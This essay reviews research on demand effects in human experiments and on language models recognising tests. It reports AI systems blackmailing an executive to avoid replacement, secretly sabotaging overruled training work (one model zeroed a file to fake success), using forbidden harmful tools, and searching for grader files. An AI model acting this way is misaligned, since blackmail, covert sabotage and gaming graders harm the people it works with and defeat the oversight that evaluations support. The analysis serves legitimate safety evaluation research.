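*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies in which experimenters deliberately varied what they told people about the expected result. On average, subjects' responses shifted towards the stated hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). This is a small effect. A randomly chosen person who heard the hypothesis would give a response that fits it better than that of a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

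The effects varied a good deal. The standard deviation of the true effects was 0.28 between studies and 0.18 within them, which combine to √(0.28² + 0.18²) ≈ 0.33. A new effect would probably fall between −0.46 and 0.89. If the effects follow a normal distribution, about a quarter are below zero, meaning that people moved away from the hypothesis when they heard it. A tester therefore cannot correct for demand by subtracting 0.21 from every result.

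Surveys provide the main contrary evidence. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known experiments in political science with more than 12,000 participants. In one, people chose between news items from different outlets, and the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their own party. Before the choice, some people received no information about the purpose, some received a hint, and others read the hypothesis in full. Mummolo and Peterson then calculated

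demand effect = (treatment effect among people told the hypothesis) − (treatment effect among people told nothing).

If people were trying to be good subjects, the difference should have been positive, but the researchers found no effect on average. In a further survey, telling some people the opposite hypothesis, that partisans would choose outlets critical of their own party, didn't change the result either.

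To test whether participants were willing to help but didn't know how, Mummolo and Peterson offered some of them a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. In one experiment, they asked participants whether the United States should use force against a country developing nuclear weapons, which they described to some participants as a democracy. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the effect of that description by 14 percentage points. Among people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics, it had no detectable effect. Some participants could therefore produce the expected result, but did so only when paid.

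Many participants also failed to take in what they had read. Without any information, 33% picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In the first survey, reading the hypothesis in full raised the share of correct answers by only 14 to 19 percentage points. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) credits Sood with the objection that the surveys found no demand effects because participants hadn't taken in the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson agree that inattention is part of the explanation, but they see it as a reason to trust online surveys, since people who don't notice the hypothesis can't act on it.

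Inattention is probably not the whole explanation. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports on 2,254 people who played a money-sharing game, judged a moral dilemma, or received material meant to change their attitude to a group. Telling them the hypothesis changed what they believed the study was about, but had no detectable effect on their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence from experimental economics and also concludes that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

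These results are reassuring about online surveys but apply less well to role-play tests. A survey participant usually sees only one version of the material, so to help the researcher she would have to work out what the other group saw and how her answer should differ from theirs. A subject in an assertiveness role-play only has to see that he is expected to be firm. He also has an experimenter in front of him whom he may want to please, which the online participant does not. When Nichols and Maner had a confederate tell 100 laboratory subjects the supposed hypothesis in person, the subjects tended to confirm it, though this depended on how they felt about the experiment and the experimenter.

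Mummolo and Peterson also distinguish confirming a hypothesis from giving the socially approved answer, and their experiments tested only the first. A role-play subject who wants to look capable may reply more firmly than usual, whatever he thinks the hypothesis is. This could be why telling subjects to be assertive had clear effects in the role-play studies, while revealing a hypothesis had so little effect in surveys. The instructions asked for a particular behaviour that the subjects knew how to produce.

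### Role-play in place of deception

Psychologists often lied about the purpose of their experiments so that subjects wouldn't guess it. By the 1960s so many students knew this that they distrusted even honest experimenters, and one of Orne's subjects told him, "Psychologists always lie!" Critics also thought the lying was wrong. In 1967 the social psychologist Herbert Kelman suggested telling subjects the truth and asking them to role-play instead.

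Jonathan Freedman objected in 1969 that role-play would show psychologists how people guess they would behave rather than how they actually behave. Experiments are needed because these guesses are sometimes wrong, and a researcher cannot tell from role-play alone which ones are.

Stanley Milgram's obedience study, published in 1963, shows how wrong guesses about people's behaviour can be. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another man electric shocks of increasing strength. The volunteers didn't know that the shocks were fake and that the man was working with the experimenter. Of 40 volunteers, 26 (65%) continued to the end of the scale, at 450 volts. Milgram had described the procedure to 14 psychology students at Yale and asked what share of people would go that far. Their average answer was 1.2%.

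Those students only imagined the situation. In 1978 Daniel Geller had people act it out, with an experimenter giving the orders, and reported levels of obedience broadly comparable to Milgram's. Freedman's objection therefore seems to apply more to people who predict their behaviour from a description than to people who respond to someone pressing them. Schwartz and Gottman found a similar gap between hypothetical and acted replies.

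Similar rates don't prove that the role-players obeyed for the same reasons as Milgram's volunteers. Milgram's volunteers believed that they were hurting someone, which gave them a strong reason to stop. The role-players knew that nobody was being hurt, so they had little reason to stop. In the experiment by Higgins, Alonso and Pendleton, by contrast, the role-players refused more readily. Pretence can therefore make people look firmer or more yielding than they are, depending on whether refusing or giving in would have had worse consequences in real life.

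Accurate guesses are also hard to interpret. Corneille and Béna discuss a series of studies in which researchers reproduced known psychological effects by describing a task to participants, who never performed it. This could mean that people understand their own minds well, or that the original subjects had acted on the same common knowledge, so that the original effect was partly a product of demand. Agreement between a role-play and real behaviour therefore doesn't alone show that the role-play measures the same process.

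### Candidates who guess correctly

Research on hiring suggests that guessing the purpose of a test doesn't always make its results worse. Many employers use assessment centres, where candidates spend a day on simulated work tasks, often including a role-play such as a meeting with an angry customer. Assessors score the candidates on qualities such as persuasiveness or planning, but the employer usually doesn't tell candidates which ones.

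Martin Kleinmann and his colleagues asked candidates after each exercise what they thought the assessors had been looking for, and compared their answers with the actual criteria. Candidates who guessed more accurately tended to get better marks. They also tended to get higher ratings from their supervisors at work, which suggests that rewarding this skill is not a flaw in the exercises. The researchers concluded that working out what a situation requires is a useful skill in most jobs. For example, an employee who realises that an angry customer mainly wants an apology will do better both in the exercise and in the shop.

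This has an odd consequence for anyone who wants to remove the effect of guessing from the scores. Suppose that test marks correlate 0.30 with job performance, and that skill at guessing correlates 0.40 with test marks and 0.25 with job performance. (These figures are invented.) The correlation between marks and job performance among people who are equally good at guessing is

(0.30 − 0.40 × 0.25) / √((1 − 0.40²)(1 − 0.25²)) ≈ 0.23.

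Removing the skill makes the test a worse predictor. Kleinmann's group found the same pattern in real data.

One weakness is that supervisors provided the measure of job performance, and supervisors' ratings of the supermarket cashiers had matched maximal performance more closely than typical performance. Candidates who are good at working out what an assessor wants are probably also good at working out what a supervisor wants, so they might do better than others only when the supervisor is watching.

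The finding may also transfer poorly to assertiveness. An employer wants people who can see what a situation requires, and a candidate who does so in a role-play has shown a relevant skill. But that skill is often not what unassertive people lack. Schwartz and Gottman's subjects knew what a good refusal sounded like, so recognising that a role-play calls for one would not show that they could refuse a friend.

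## Do language models change their behaviour when a test is recognisable?

Language models learn from text that includes accounts of famous psychology experiments and their results. A model tested with one of these experiments may therefore have already learned what subjects usually do, which psychologists take care to hide from human participants.

In his conformity experiment, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several confederates had given the same wrong answer aloud. The right answer was obvious, but participants went along with the confederates a little over a third of the time. A language model that does the same may be yielding to social pressure, recognising the experiment and behaving as Asch's subjects did, or repeating answers from its training text. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) introduced PsyAgentBench, which reruns classic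 experiments on language models to separate these explanations.

### Naming the experiment

In Bose's version of Asch's experiment, five scripted participants write their answers into a shared transcript before the model gives its own. Bose varied three parts of the prompt and tested every combination:

1. **Label.** The named prompt tells the model that it is a participant in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. The blind prompt presents the same task as a routine group exercise.
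2. **Content.** The textbook version uses lines, as Asch did. The invented version uses strings of symbols, which the model is unlikely to have met in this setting.
3. **Persona.** One prompt describes the model as someone who is "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly". Another describes it as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". A third gives no persona.

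The table shows how often three models without a persona gave the group's wrong answer. Each figure comes from 120 trials.

| Model | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 39.2% |

Naming the experiment made almost no difference to the Llama models. But gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, went from never following the group to following it in most of the textbook trials. In its replies, it gave the correct answer and then wrote that it would go with the group. Bose warns that such explanations don't reveal what caused the answer, but they make it unlikely that the model simply misjudged the lines.

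Conformity fell to 39.2% when Bose replaced the lines with symbols, so familiar content accounts for part of the effect. The remaining conformity is unlikely to come from memorised answers, because the symbol task was invented.

Under the blind prompt, gpt-oss-120B conformed less than Asch's participants did, but an evaluator who used only the named prompt would report that it conforms far more than people do. The blind prompt gives a fairer comparison, because Asch's participants didn't know that he was studying conformity. It is also closer to measuring typical behaviour, although few real users ask a chatbot to match lines after five others have answered.

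The label may work as an instruction, since telling a model that it is in a conformity experiment comes close to asking it to conform. Because the prompt had already named the experiment, Bose doesn't claim that the model recognised it. An experimenter could test for recognition by leaving out the name and checking whether the task's setup alone produces the same behaviour. She could also give the conformity task the wrong name. If the model then behaved as that name suggested, it would be following the label rather than the task.

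Bose's other experiments show that naming an effect doesn't always produce it. In the framing experiment, the model chose between a certain outcome and a gamble, which the prompt described in terms of either gains or losses. People choose the certain outcome more often when they read about gains. The measure was

framing effect = P(certain option, given gains) − P(certain option, given losses).

With the blind prompt, the framing effect in gpt-oss-120B was 0.02. With the named prompt it was 0.994 − 0.375 ≈ 0.62, compared with about 0.50 in people. It rose to 0.79 in an invented scenario, so the model can't just have been reproducing the textbook percentages. The model may still have learned what result to expect from a framing experiment. Each version used only one scenario, so the increase from 0.62 to 0.79 might not appear in others.

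The label had no such effect in the sunk-cost experiment. People tend to continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, but gpt-oss-120B hardly ever did so under either prompt. The model has presumably learned about this effect too, so it should have shown it here if it acts out whatever the label names. However, the prompts stated that abandoning the project was cheaper, which may have outweighed the label. Naming the experiment also made little difference in the test of anchoring, the pull of a suggested number on someone's estimate. The model ignored the suggested number when it knew the true figure and nearly repeated it when the quantity was invented.

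Bose ran the conformity experiment on all three models but ran the other experiments only on gpt-oss-120B. The contrast between effects that depend on the label and effects that don't may therefore be specific to that model.

### Personas and refusals

The sceptical persona eliminated conformity in all three models. The agreeable persona increased it when the prompt also named the experiment. With both in the prompt, gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 96.7% of textbook trials and 85.8% of invented ones. Llama 3.3 70B, which had hardly conformed without a persona, did so in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of invented ones. This gap suggests that it was reproducing memorised material about Asch's experiment specifically. The comparison between models is less certain, because the Llama models had error rates of up to 10% on the symbol task even without a group.

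Personas had different effects in the other experiments. When Bose named the framing experiment, the sceptical persona reversed the effect, from 0.62 to −0.32 in the textbook scenario. In an experiment on returning favours, the agreeable persona always granted a burdensome request and the sceptical one almost never did, whether or not the person asking had done it a favour. The experiment could therefore no longer measure the favour's influence.

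The persona sentences also overlap with the behaviour Bose scored. "Comfortable disagreeing with others" is close to an instruction not to conform. Bose therefore treats the results as effects of two particular sentences, not as evidence of how an agreeable or sceptical character would behave.

gpt-oss-120B sometimes refused to take part in Bose's experiment on favouritism between groups. Bose asked it to divide points between groups based on something trivial, such as preferring one painter to another. Psychologists have found that people favour their own group even when the groups are formed this way.

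| Groups and prompt | No persona | Agreeable | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting preference, blind | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Painting preference, named | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Invented groups, blind | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Invented groups, named | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

When the model had no persona, naming the experiment increased refusals for the painting groups and reduced them for the invented groups formed by a coin flip. Bose suggests that the name made it clearer that dividing points between fictional groups was harmless. A recognisable test can therefore make the same model more or less likely to refuse.

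Both personas reduced refusals, including the one that was comfortable disagreeing. A persona that makes a model better at resisting a group may therefore also make it less likely to decline a task, which is another reason to score pushback and refusal separately. Bose tested only two personas, so it isn't clear whether any assigned character would reduce refusals or whether the wording of these two did.

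Refusals also distort the other scores. Bose could calculate favouritism only from trials in which the model divided the points, and refusals removed different shares of trials from the conditions being compared. The software at first counted refusals as unreadable output because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model had used curly ones.

### Cues in names and wording

Evaluators rarely name the experiment in a prompt, but smaller cues can also change the result. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks that they could complete with either a safe tool or a harmful one. The system prompt forbade the harmful tool and explained the damage it would cause. The safe tool always returned an error, and the model received up to twelve increasingly urgent messages to finish the task. The researchers measured the share of scenarios in which the model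 ever used the harmful tool.

The scenarios used two kinds of name for the harmful tool. In one scenario, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool did the same thing under both names, and the warnings about its consequences didn't change.

| Model | Harmful-sounding name | Harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 15.8% | 59.3% |
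| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The models that looked safest with the harmful-sounding names were among the most sensitive to the change. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that these models rely on alarming words instead of reasoning about consequences. The models may also have treated an alarming name as a sign of a test. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the name is evidence of both harm and a test. Either way, the lower scores would be a poor guide to how a model treats dangerous tools with bland names.

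One of the six kinds of pressure message told the model that fewer of its actions were being reviewed and that it was less likely to be caught. All six kinds increased use of the harmful tool. This doesn't show that the models behaved worse because they thought nobody was watching, since the safe tool had been failing repeatedly and the other kinds of message had similar effects.

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, varied whether prompts for testing gender bias mentioned gender and whether they gave an explicit instruction, as tests usually do. The plainest version of one prompt was "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear [physical attribute] is", where the attribute was a phrase such as "long hair". The most test-like version asked which gendered pronoun came to mind and ended with "The pronoun is:".

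For each version, they calculated the probabilities that six open models gave to "he", "she" and "they". They measured the difference between two versions as

shift = ½ × (|change in P(he)| + |change in P(she)| + |change in P(they)|).

If the pronoun probabilities moved from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the shift would be 0.3. The shift ranges from 0, when the wording makes no difference, to 1, when the model switches completely from one pronoun to another. Most of the models had an average shift of about 0.5, and mentions of gender generally had more effect than instructions. Test-like wording moved the models away from "he" and towards "they". When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in two published tests, the bias scores changed and sometimes reversed.

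The model may be giving the fair answer because it has noticed a test of fairness, but asking for a gendered pronoun also changes the question, so some shift would be unsurprising even in a model that couldn't recognise a test. Gao and Kreiss don't infer awareness. They point out that a model could have learned that neutral pronouns are more common in texts resembling bias tests and reproduce that pattern without representing the situation as a test. Similar caution applies to personality questionnaires, where Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that models gave more socially desirable answers when the test was recognisable.

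### Can models tell tests from ordinary use?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. Researchers measure it by asking the model, by searching the reasoning it writes before its answer, or by examining its internal activity.

In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), twelve models read transcripts from tests and from real use, and estimated the probability that each came from a test. The researchers scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each family of closed models, newer releases scored higher than older ones.

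AUROC measures only how well a model ranks transcripts, so a model could score well and still call nearly everything a test. Models do tend to overuse that label when asked directly whether a conversation is a test, evidently because the question suggests that it might be one. When researchers asked five models about 976 conversations, half from benchmarks and half from real use, four classified most of the real conversations as tests.

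Searching the models' written reasoning produced the opposite error, classifying almost all the conversations as real, including the tests. A model that doesn't write that a prompt looks like a test may still have recognised it as one.

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separated test prompts from real chatbot conversations in models of different sizes and designs. The two were already distinguishable in base models, which had only learned to continue text, and the difference became clearer after training on example answers. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also reports that probes can tell the two apart, and warns that models may easily identify current tests of deception.

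A probe that successfully separates test prompts from ordinary ones shows that the model contains information about the difference, but not that the model uses it. Test prompts may also be tidier or longer than what ordinary users type, so the probe could be detecting style rather than anything like a belief about testing.

Whether recognition distorts a test depends on how often the model recognises it and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share t of real tests and a share r of ordinary conversations. It is firm in a share a of the conversations that it suspects and in a share b of the rest. If tests and ordinary conversations are otherwise alike, then

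firmness in tests − firmness in ordinary use = (t − r) × (a − b).

In an invented example, a model suspects 80% of tests (t) and 15% of ordinary conversations (r), and is firm in 90% of those it suspects (a) and 60% of the others (b). It is therefore firm in 84% of tests but only 64.5% of ordinary conversations, a gap of 19.5 percentage points. AUROC gives information about t and r, but not about a or b. If a equals b, a model can recognise every test without distorting the result.

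To estimate how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers would ideally change whether the model treats a prompt as a test without changing the prompt. They can attempt this by steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's internal activity that makes the model treat the prompt as more or less like a test. They also need to add unrelated patterns for comparison, because any large intervention might disturb the model's behaviour.

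Abdelnabi and colleagues investigate steering in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025). Summarising this and another study, Bose reports that models refused more when they took a prompt for an audit and complied more when they took it for a hypothetical. They carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often on prompts they recognised as unreal. Evaluators therefore can't assume that recognising a test always makes a model look safer.

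### When a model says that the scene is real

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) compares runs in which a model called the scene real with runs in which it called it a test. The model plays Alex, an AI agent with access to a fictional company's email. Alex learns that an executive who plans to replace it later that day is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity to blackmail him.

The researchers added a notice telling the model that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and to consider which before proceeding. They ran the scene 500 times with Claude Opus 4.

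| What the model said | Share of runs | Blackmail rate within those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The scene is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| The scene is a test | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No verdict | 13.8% | Not given |

If the verdict caused the difference, the test would greatly underestimate how often the model would blackmail someone in a situation it believed was real. Anthropic raises this possibility but cautions that the model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

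The comparison isn't randomised either. Random assignment would make the two groups of runs otherwise alike on average. Here the groups depend on whether the model called the scene real, and whatever led it to do so may also have led it to blackmail.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that in 100 of 500 runs the model becomes absorbed in the story early on, and in the other 400 it stays detached. It blackmails in 60% of absorbed runs and 5% of detached ones, whatever it says about testing. It calls the scene real in 90 of the absorbed runs and 20 of the detached ones, and a test in all the others. The blackmail rates would then be

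among runs called real: (0.60 × 90 + 0.05 × 20) / 110 = 50%

among runs called tests: (0.60 × 10 + 0.05 × 380) / 390 ≈ 6.4%.

These rates are close to Anthropic's, although the verdict has no effect on behaviour in the example. Causation could also run the other way, with the model settling on a plan first and then describing the scene to fit it.

The researchers did control whether the prompt contained the notice, so comparing runs with and without it is more informative. Without the notice, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs in one version of the scene and 96% in another. With the notice, it blackmailed in about 80 of the runs that had a verdict, judging by the rates in the table. The overall rate with the notice was between 16% and 30%, depending on how many of the 69 runs without a verdict also involved blackmail.

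If the prompts were otherwise the same, raising the possibility of a test greatly reduced blackmail. The researchers asked the model to think about its next steps in both conditions, so extra reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation. Mentioning a possible test may still have encouraged the model to behave well, whatever it concluded about the scene.

Not all newer models show the same split. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of a research agent on a fictional project to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The agent had already objected, and its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one case it replaced a file with zeros, so that the training appeared to succeed but removed nothing.

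Gemini 3.1 Pro said that the scene might be a test in 12 of the 20 runs, while models from outside the Gemini family each did so in at most 2 of 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a test (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are about 32% to 81% and 22% to 78%, so the data are compatible with a large difference in either direction. Lynch and colleagues find it striking that the model that most often suspected a test also interfered in secret most often, but they warn against concluding that suspicion caused the interference.

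### Could training teach a model to guess what the grader wants?

Orne thought that volunteers guessed the purpose of an experiment because they wanted it to succeed. A language model could acquire a similar habit without that wish. Its training text describes how developers train and test models, so it has the material to reason about what a grader might reward. Suppose it occasionally does this during a task. Graders are imperfect, and one might give credit for a cautious tone even when caution isn't needed. Runs in which the model guesses the criteria may therefore score slightly higher than runs in which it simply does the task.

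Reinforcement learning reinforces behaviour that scores well, so it would gradually make a model more likely to guess what the grader wants. This could happen without the developer intending it or the model having a hidden goal. In a test of pushback, such a model might hold its position if the prompt suggested that the grader valued independence, and give way if it suggested that the grader valued agreeableness.

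*Stress-Testing Deliberative Alignment* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, compares versions of an experimental model from early and late in reinforcement learning aimed at improving its capabilities. The early version explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 2.0% of runs, and the late version did so in 20.6%. In its reasoning, the late version considered what "the scoring may reward" and tried to recall similar tests. In one environment, it searched for files with names such as "grader" or "evaluate".

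A small advantage could produce an increase of this size. The odds of reasoning about evaluation grew by a factor of

(0.206 / 0.794) / (0.020 / 0.980) ≈ 12.7.

If each training step raised the odds by only 0.25%, the change would take about 1,000 steps. Real training is less regular, and the calculation shows only that a small reward advantage would be enough for guessing to spread. The figures also cover only what the model wrote down, so if its reasoning became longer or more explicit during training, some of the increase could have come from remarks it had previously left out.

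Apollo Research and OpenAI interpreted the model's behaviour in terms of scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to comply. A scheming model would also have reason to work out how a test is scored, because a bad result might lead its developers to retrain it. Scheming and the habit of guessing therefore explain the search for the grading files equally well. The model's reasoning in those cases ended with the score and mentioned no further aim, which favours habit, the simpler explanation. This is weak evidence, since a model with a hidden goal might not write it down.

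The two accounts make different predictions when nothing suggests a test. A habit of guessing should fade, because nothing prompts the model to think about a grader, but a scheming model should keep pursuing its goal. Convincingly telling the model that nobody is grading it should also reduce guessing. The result would be harder to interpret for scheming, because a model with a hidden goal might think the message is a trick and keep behaving well. *Stress-Testing Deliberative Alignment* used only test-like environments, where both accounts predict frequent reasoning about graders.

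## How far does an instructed persona change a model's firmness?

A persona instruction makes explicit what the wording of a test may only imply. A sentence describing the model as sceptical eliminated conformity in all three models Bose tested, much as people became more assertive when psychologists told them to reply like graduates of an assertiveness course. The instruction is text, usually in the system prompt, and doesn't retrain the model, so it competes with the character that developers have trained the model to play.

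Persona instructions vary in how much behaviour they specify. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of kinds of sycophancy, specifies a persona that is "direct and analytically rigorous" and keeps its position under pushback if it believes it is correct. Another evaluator might write only "You are a retired judge" and leave the model to work out how a judge would behave.

### The default character

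A language model first learns to continue text of every kind, so it can write lines for many characters. Developers then train it to answer as one of them, a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this default character in the internal activity of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and had another model write five system prompts for each.
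2. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. It also gave 1,200 replies as itself.
3. A judging model removed replies that didn't express the role. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the remaining replies, which gave them one list of numbers, or vector, for each role.
4. They subtracted the average vector of the fully played roles from the average vector of the default replies.

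The resulting direction is called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on the axis is h · v, where h is the model's activity while it writes the reply and v is the axis scaled to length 1. A high value means that the model is close to its default character.

Lu and colleagues also found the main dimension along which the roles differed. It ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the default assistant lay only 3% of the way in from one end. On each of the next nine dimensions, it was at least 27% of the way in. The default is therefore an extreme character in this one respect, and most personas pull the model away from it in the same direction. Almost the same dimensions appeared in Gemma before it was trained to chat, so that training seems to select a character from an existing range.

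Pushing the models along the axis changed how fully they adopted a persona. When Qwen had the role of a debugger and a user asked its name, it said it was Qwen. After being pushed away from the assistant end, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. An evaluator who gives two models the same persona may therefore find that one adopts it much more fully than the other.

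The default also shifts without any persona. Lu and colleagues used other models to play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The tested models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the simulated user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user talked about emotional troubles or pressed them about the nature of AI. The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, so a test with no instruction doesn't sample one fixed character.

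A role's position on the axis doesn't measure its firmness. The roles least like Llama's default include both the zealot, who would presumably never give up a claim, and the fool, who might accept anything. Distance from the default is more consistently linked to refusal. The further a reply was from the default, the more often the model answered a harmful question in its next reply, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation, and the character also matters. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

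In a further experiment, the researchers stopped the models from drifting past a limit τ by changing their activity to

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and returns the position to 5. If the position is 6, the formula changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama, this adjustment reduced harmful answers to persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on ability tests. Personas can therefore weaken refusals, and part of the effect seems to depend on how far they move a model from its default.

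### The link between persona and refusal

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, examined the link between persona and refusal in two smaller models. They computed a compliant-persona direction by comparing the models' activity under instructions to be compliant with their activity under instructions to be the opposite. They computed a refusal direction similarly, from 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests. They then added the compliant direction to the models' activity, tested the models on 313 harmful requests, and checked whether removing the direction restored the refusals.

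| Share of harmful requests refused | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant direction added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, then removed in the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, then removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, then a random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

A model processes text in successive stages called layers. Zhong and Li emphasise Llama's recovery to 96.8%, but that result came from removing the compliant direction in the layer that had just received it, which largely undoes the change. The results from two layers later are more informative because the model had by then begun to process the altered activity. Removing the compliant direction there still restored most refusals, while removing a random direction had no effect.

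The directions for the compliant persona and for refusal were only weakly opposed, so the persona doesn't simply cancel refusal. The cosine between them was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where −1 means exact opposites and 0 means unrelated directions. Strengthening the refusal direction in an early layer of Llama left refusals at 2.6%, but strengthening it in two late layers raised them to 65.5%. Zhong and Li infer that the model still computes a refusal and that the persona stops it from reaching the answer.

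The compliant direction was also almost unrelated to the Assistant Axis, with cosines of 0.10 and 0.13. A model can therefore become more compliant without leaving its default character, and an evaluator who monitored only drift along the axis could miss the change.

Zhong and Li altered the models' activity directly, so these results don't show what a written persona would do. The intervention was also crude. When Llama stopped refusing, 42.2% of its replies complied with the request and 56.2% were incoherent.

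Not every trait that sounds compliant is linked to refusal. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reports that reducing sycophancy inside models did not consistently strengthen their refusals, and that increasing it barely changed them.

### How long models hold a position

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested how instructions affect a model's pushback against users. Their benchmark, SYCON-Bench, has 500 conversations with five user turns each. In 100 of them, the model defends an assigned side of a debate while the user keeps disagreeing. In another 200, the user takes a stereotype for granted, and in the remaining 200, the user's question contains a false premise. The score is the average number of turns for which the model holds the expected position, up to about 5.

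The ordinary prompt described the model as a helpful assistant. A second prompt had it reason as a man called Andrew, because people can sometimes judge their own situation more objectively when they think of themselves in the third person. A third told it to avoid sycophancy, and a fourth combined the Andrew persona with that instruction.

| Model and scenario | Helpful assistant | Andrew | Told not to be sycophantic | Andrew and told |
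|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, debate | 2.44 | 4.56 | 1.76 | 4.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, stereotype | 0.85 | 1.61 | 1.47 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, false premise | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.59 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek-v3, debate | 4.16 | 4.40 | 3.88 | 4.70 |
| DeepSeek-v3, stereotype | 1.99 | 2.64 | 3.71 | 4.25 |
| DeepSeek-v3, false premise | 2.88 | 2.87 | 3.12 | 2.69 |

In debates, the Andrew persona helped Llama hold out for about two more turns, while a direct instruction not to be sycophantic made it give way sooner. But Hong and colleagues had told the model which side to take and to maintain that position, and the user repeated the same objection without giving a reason. Holding out for five turns under these conditions shows that the model remembers and follows its instructions, not that it would defend a judgement of its own.

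When the model had to keep to a fact against a false premise in the user's question, no prompt had a clear effect in any of the 11 models tested. Ignorance doesn't explain this, because the models recognised between 51% and 75% of the premises they had let pass as false when Hong and colleagues asked about them directly. The models could therefore have been firmer. The false-premise scores are less certain than the debate scores because GPT-4o, which judged the replies, agreed with human judges on 81% of false-premise cases and 98% of debates. Judging errors could hide a small effect, but probably not one as large as Andrew's effect on Llama in debates.

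The stereotype conversations are evidence that instructions can make a model firmer even when it has no assigned side to defend. DeepSeek-v3 held out nearly twice as long in these conversations when told not to be sycophantic. The instruction may have made it clear that the model could question the user's assumptions.

*FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark of sycophancy, criticises SYCON-Bench for never giving the model a good reason to change its position. Any change counts as a failure, so the model that changes position least gets the best score.

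### Asking for disagreement

Later studies have tried more direct requests for candour. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses two such instructions. The mild one tells the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing and to point out mistakes gently. The assertive one tells it not to change its answer merely because the user pushes back, which is almost the same as the rule used to score a firmness test.

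Asking for candour doesn't always produce it. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, added a user's opinion to contested yes-or-no questions and measured how far it swayed six models. Their score is

S = log₁₀(share of "yes" answers when the user suggests yes / share of "yes" answers when the user suggests no).

The formula also adds a tiny constant to both shares to avoid division by zero. A model that answers "yes" to 60% of questions when the user leans towards "yes", and to 30% when the user leans towards "no", scores log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30. A score of 0 means the user's opinion makes no difference.

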